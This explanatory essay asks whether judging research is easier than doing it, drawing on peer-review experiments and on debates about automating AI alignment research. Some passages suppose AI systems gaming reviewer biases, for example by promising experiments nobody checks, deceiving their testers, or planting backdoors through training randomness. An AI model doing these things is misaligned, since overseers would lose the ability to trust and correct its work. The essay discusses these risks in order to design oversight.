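According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic graders, random errors scale down the training signal by the same factor, the share of good work accepted minus the share of bad work accepted. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee accepted 49% of the papers the other had accepted and 14.9% of those the other had rejected. If the other committee had always been right, the signal would be 0.49 − 0.149, or about a third of a perfect judge's. Learning would be slower, but the signal would still point towards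 better papers.

Errors are systematic if they depend on some feature of the work, such as its format or a particular word. The model can learn to produce that feature, whereas it cannot learn to cause a random error. Averaging over many examples makes even a small bias easy to detect. In the 2024 study, individual overall scores for AI ideas had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Suppose reviewers score 10,000 such proposals, half of which contain a phrase that raises the score by 0.3 points. The difference between the two groups' averages would vary by chance by only about 0.03 points, so the effect of the phrase would be clear.

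Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty graders. When the graders systematically rejected some correct answers, the effects were similar to those of random noise. Systematically accepting some wrong answers did more harm. Depending on the error, the model stopped improving too early or its performance collapsed. The researchers could see the damage because arithmetic has right answers, but a developer who trained a model on review scores might see only that the scores were going up.

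In the studies of AI-generated ideas, reviewers gave almost no weight to feasibility, so such a model might have little reason to propose feasible experiments. It might also learn to promise studies with native speakers, because reviewers liked the plan and would never find out whether anyone carried it out. If AI systems did the reviewing, the model could learn the wording they prefer.

A developer could look for such biases by running a random sample of proposals, including some with low scores, and checking whether the scores had predicted the results. This is expensive with human researchers, since the 43 projects that Si and colleagues commissioned took about 4,400 hours. It is becoming much cheaper for small computer experiments. When Kanke had single AI models propose experiments in sets of five, proposing and running each set cost about $15 on average.

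Training directly on the results would avoid the reviewers' bias, but it can introduce a different one if the model chooses its own test. In *rTaste*, experiments that went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways passed their tests less often than the others, although they were sound, valuable and new at least as often. Rewarding a model for each experiment that passed would therefore encourage it to propose obvious ones.

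## Does the record show that judging research is not easier than doing it?

A leading proposal for making future AI systems safe is to have AI systems do most of the necessary research while people check the results. This depends on somebody being able to judge research. Peer review is the best-studied case of judging research, and its judgments are unreliable, so its record seems to count against the proposal.

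Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used some of the same data in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) to argue the opposite, that evaluation is generally easier than generation. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. If alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) is similar, people could leave most of it to AI systems and spend their own time checking it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces a much wider disagreement about AI to the same question, because delegating work is generally practical only if the work is generally easy to check.

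### Do the plans depend on judging research?

Perhaps less than they seem to. By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, and reported in *Alignment is not solved* that work during much of 2025 had brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. But Leike thought automated research could go ahead anyway, because many alignment problems have a measurable goal. One measure, "performance gap recovered", applies when a weak AI model supervises the training of a stronger one:

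(strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. A program can calculate this fraction, so AI agents can work on raising it without anyone reading their papers.

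The calculation needs correct answers, though, and the method is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Someone still has to judge whether success on tasks with known answers will carry over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the judgments people are likely to get wrong, since researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see what it does. In a post on X that April, Leike (2026) seemed to accept that measurable problems are the exception, writing that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

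People can also judge the process that produced the work instead of the work itself. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that a reader who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook can still consider the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed the book. Developers could train an AI system on easy problems, check how it does on harder ones, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to check. This still starts from work that somebody can judge, and Carlsmith warns that it fails if the system is deliberately misleading its testers.

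Both approaches reduce the number of judgments people must make. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis, doubts that they reduce it as much as Leike hopes. In a comment on Leike's 2026 post, Pfau points out that even routine coding involves deciding what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. Nobody could double-check all those choices.

### Twelve hours against a thousand

Leike's 2022 case that judging research is easier than doing it relies partly on the second NeurIPS experiment. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours. Yet the two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions about orals and spotlights. Leike called this agreement incredibly high for so little effort, and compared it with the 70–80% agreement among people who label AI outputs for OpenAI.

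Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Random committees would have agreed on about 65% of the accept or reject decisions. For orals and spotlights, random choice would have given 94.1% agreement, close to the actual 94.6%, because both sets of committees passed over nearly all of the papers. The comparison with OpenAI's labellers is misleading because it also ignores chance agreement. If the labellers were choosing between two equally likely options, 75% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.5, compared with 0.34 for the committees.

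Leike's argument can still hold after these corrections, because it requires only that a small effort yield some useful information. The committees did much better than chance on acceptances while spending about 1% as much time as the authors. But neither this result nor the disagreements show whether judging research is easier or harder than doing it. Comparing the two would require a standard of good research that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions, and a measure of how much effort people need to meet that standard and how much they need to recognise work that meets it.

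Leike concludes that evaluation is easier at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. That is a very favourable example, because the committee's decision determines whether a paper succeeds at that task. A committee's approval doesn't make a false theory true or a failing safety method work.

For checking AI research, how often reviewers miss a serious flaw matters more than how often they agree on a ranking. BMJ reviewers found, on average, only 2.58 of the nine major errors in their first test paper, which is worrying. AI assistance may help. Leike describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant found 50% more flaws than people without one. The same improvement would take the BMJ reviewers to about 3.9 errors, still fewer than half. However, the experiment Leike describes used a different and easier task, and AI assistants have improved a great deal since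 2022.

### What a laboratory could do that reviewers can't

Conference reviewers are volunteers with several papers to review and a few hours for each. An AI company could pay specialists to spend weeks on one result, run the code and repeat the experiments. Leike suggests letting AI models try many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. Reviewers almost never get to replicate results, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a well-funded team would miss.

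The extra time would help most with questions that have a checkable answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a surprising result was luck. It would probably help less with judging significance. Co-authors know their own papers as well as anyone, and they still disagreed about how to rank two of them about a third of the time. Repeating an experiment also won't reveal a mistake that every repetition shares, such as a bug in the code that calculates the score.

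In another way, peer review is easier than checking AI research. Most authors want to be right as well as published, and nobody has trained them on thousands of reviewers' verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems for human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. The systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers who have learned where people usually go wrong may not think to look for these.

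Deliberate deception would be harder still to catch. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. That is reasonable if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, but not if the suspect is far cleverer than the detective. Leike made a similar exception in 2022, giving the example of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. An AI system could plant one in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the code. Leike thought that if the code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

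### Experiments and arguments

Carlsmith expects some kinds of research to be much easier to judge than others. The easiest is work that aims to improve a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. What Carlsmith calls normal science is harder to judge, but experiments or mathematics still limit what people can reasonably believe. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, which people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it.

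Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check an idea, not by how anyone came up with it. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because it made predictions that physicists could test. Much alignment research is also experimental, and Carlsmith thinks people can judge that work about as well as biology or physics. Carlsmith is more worried about work such as identifying new dangers, planning an overall strategy or writing a safety case (an argument that a system is safe to use).

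The NeurIPS results are some evidence against this view. Most machine-learning papers report experiments or mathematics, yet committees disagreed on about half of the acceptances. But Carlsmith's evidence is that experts in the experimental sciences have come to agree and made progress over many years, which can happen even if their first judgments of new papers are poor. This suggests that these fields owe much of their success to what happens after review. Conceptual work may never be tested in an equivalent way, or only after people have acted on it.

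Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do enough experimental research to improve how people judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find readers who miss them, and test which kinds of help from AI let those readers spot them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce those results. The first test is much like the BMJ's and has the same weakness. A method that catches planted mistakes may not catch mistakes that the experimenters and the readers both make.

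### Why science can live with bad decisions

Science has made progress despite unreliable reviewing, so unreliable judgment need not ruin a research programme. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper to another journal or conference, where reviewers may judge it differently, and later research can correct mistakes that reviewers missed. The argument against automated research is sound only if these safeguards fail when AI systems do the work.

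Resubmission gives good papers another chance after a rejection, but it also helps bad ones. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates, using simulations based on the NeurIPS experiments, that a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance. After five independent attempts, its chance of being accepted at least once would be about 23%. Human authors lose months with each attempt, which limits how often they try, but an AI system could revise and resubmit within minutes. If a judge overlooks a flaw 15% of the time, independently on each attempt, work with that flaw has an 80% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

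For a conference, rejecting a good paper and accepting a bad one are both ordinary mistakes. In safety research, accepting a flawed result can be far worse, so unlimited resubmission would be dangerous. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and showing the judge every earlier rejection.

Having different judges helps because they make different mistakes. In the comment on Leike's post, Pfau argues that human science is trustworthy largely for this reason, since independent groups criticise one another. Pfau fears that much of this protection would disappear if one model, or a few closely related ones, did a whole field's research. Using the same models to review the work would make the problem worse, since AI reviewers already agree with one another much more than they agree with people.

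Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To see how much the shared theory could matter, suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a safe system always passes the test in each paper, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes leave about a 0.1% chance that the system is dangerous.

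Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous system would pass every test. After ten passes, there is still a 9% chance that the system is dangerous, about ninety times the earlier figure. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce that chance. Every paper could report its test correctly, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

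Later correction can work even when everyone in a field shares a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists had to give up the aether after Michelson and Morley tested for it in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. They think this correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. It should also work for much of the research done by AI systems. For example, a useless drug is likely to fail a well-run trial even if the same model proposed it and reviewed the proposal.

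### Decisions that can't be reversed

Later correction is of little use if the first mistake does irreparable harm. Carlsmith contrasts alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where a company that spoils a training run loses time and money but can try again. If a mistake in a safety case leads people to release a dangerous system, they may not get another chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that revenue will eventually show whether capabilities research has worked, while alignment research may have only fallible human judgment to go by.

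Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system is trying to deceive people. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. Ordinary mistakes could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, and people might release the new system before anyone noticed the error. The new system would then help assess its successor.

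Leike replies in *Alignment is not solved* that these steps can be small. He argues that developers need a system about as good at alignment research as they are, whose work they can still read, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They can also improve their safeguards with each new model. As evidence that this can work, Leike reports that automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, found large improvements in Anthropic's models between May and November 2025.

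Small steps help if each failure shows up while people can still recover from it. But an audit is another indirect measure, and Leike expects current methods to work less well once people no longer understand what the models are doing. Peer review offers little evidence about how long failures would stay visible, because journals can retract bad papers and reviewers have rarely had to make an irreversible decision.

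### Drawing lots

Several research funders have stopped asking reviewers to make distinctions they probably can't make reliably. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding* mentions lottery trials in Austria, New Zealand and Switzerland. The British Academy began using a lottery in 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Assessors decide which applications are good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from those.

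The draw seems to have been popular. Many more scholars from ethnic minorities applied and won, and rejected applicants found the outcome easier to accept, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). More minority scholars may have won mostly because more applied. Campus Morning Mail describes an analysis of earlier rounds, which found that drawing lots would not have changed the distribution of awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region.

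The Natural Environment Research Council, or NERC (2025), has published a more detailed analysis of one of its main grant schemes, which since 2023 has been able to draw lots among proposals just below the top tier. NERC compared about 605 applications to this scheme with a similar number to the schemes it replaced. Under the old schemes, the success rate of white applicants was about 16 percentage points higher than that of other applicants. Under the new scheme the gap was about 9 points, but a change this large could easily be due to chance. Part of the change was luck in the draw, since a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points.

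NERC also calculated what would have happened if every fundable proposal had gone into the draw. Even this would have done little to narrow the gaps between groups, because a draw can't correct bias in deciding which proposals get into it. It also can't correct a mistake that assessors might share at that first stage, such as all marking down unfamiliar research.

NERC still considers the method worthwhile because it costs little and saves panels from carefully ranking proposals near the cut-off. Its analysis covered only who won, not how good the research turned out to be. Researchers who win and lose the same lottery differ only by luck, so comparing their later work would show what the money achieved. If assessors also scored the proposals before the draw, funders could test how well the scores predicted results without the distortion that comes from funding only the highest-scored proposals.

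A laboratory with hundreds of plausible AI-written proposals for cheap experiments could choose among them by lottery in the same way. A lottery makes sense when several options are good enough and a poor choice wastes only one grant or experiment. It does not help decide whether a particular AI system is safe to release.

### Many quick readings before a few slow ones

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a different way to handle inconsistent reviewers, by collecting many quick judgments of every paper and saving full reviews for the best. For every 1,000 submissions, an AI system would first reject about 200 that were badly written or contained basic errors. Researchers who had submitted other papers would then rank short summaries of the remaining 800, ten at a time, until 20 people had ranked each paper. The top 300 would get three full reviews each, and the conference would accept 245 of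 them.

Ranking ten summaries should take about an hour and a full review about two, so the process would use 3.4 hours of experts' time per submission, compared with 6 when every paper gets three full reviews. The gain in accuracy comes from averaging more judgments. In the model, a single full review has a reliability of 0.29, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.55. If a paper's place in one ranking were as informative as a full review, the average of 20 rankings would have a reliability of 0.89.

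Nobody has measured how well people judge papers from such summaries. The closest evidence comes from the ALMA telescope in Chile, where astronomers who apply for observing time rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed the same broad trends as those of expert panels and varied about as much as panelists' scores before discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if their assumptions were wrong.

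| Simulated result | Three full reviews | Staged process | Staged, rankings three times as noisy | Staged, some noise shared by all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the top 3–10% accepted | 74% | 95.5% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| Papers in the top 0.5% chosen as orals or spotlights | 37% | 97% | 83.5% | 76% |
| Accepted papers that a second run would accept | 50.5% | 72.6% | 60.4% | 56.5% |

In a second paper, Arbuzov and colleagues repeated the simulation with the noisier reviews of ICLR 2027. The staged process accepted 76% of the papers in the best quarter, compared with 53% under ICLR's actual rating scale and number of reviews. It would have taken about 87 working years of reviewing, while the conference's first round took 188.

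These figures count a paper as good if readers in general would favour it, so they can't show whether the process would select better research. Arbuzov and colleagues illustrate the problem by giving reviewers a shared bias toward polished presentation in the ordinary process with three full reviews. The committees became more consistent, with a second run accepting 56% of the same papers, up from about 50%. They also became less accurate, accepting papers that belonged in the top 3–10% only 66% of the time, down from 75%.

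The staged process might avoid that bias if a fixed format made every summary look alike, but it could introduce others. Authors could rank their rivals' papers low, and readers of short summaries might prefer work that is easy to explain and hard to dispute. Rejected authors would also get only a report from the AI system, instead of the written reviews they get now. Arbuzov and colleagues would send a random 5% of the AI system's rejections on to the next stage, to catch good papers it had wrongly rejected. A laboratory that used AI systems to filter research ideas could likewise run experiments on a random sample of the ideas they rejected, to see whether the filter had been right.
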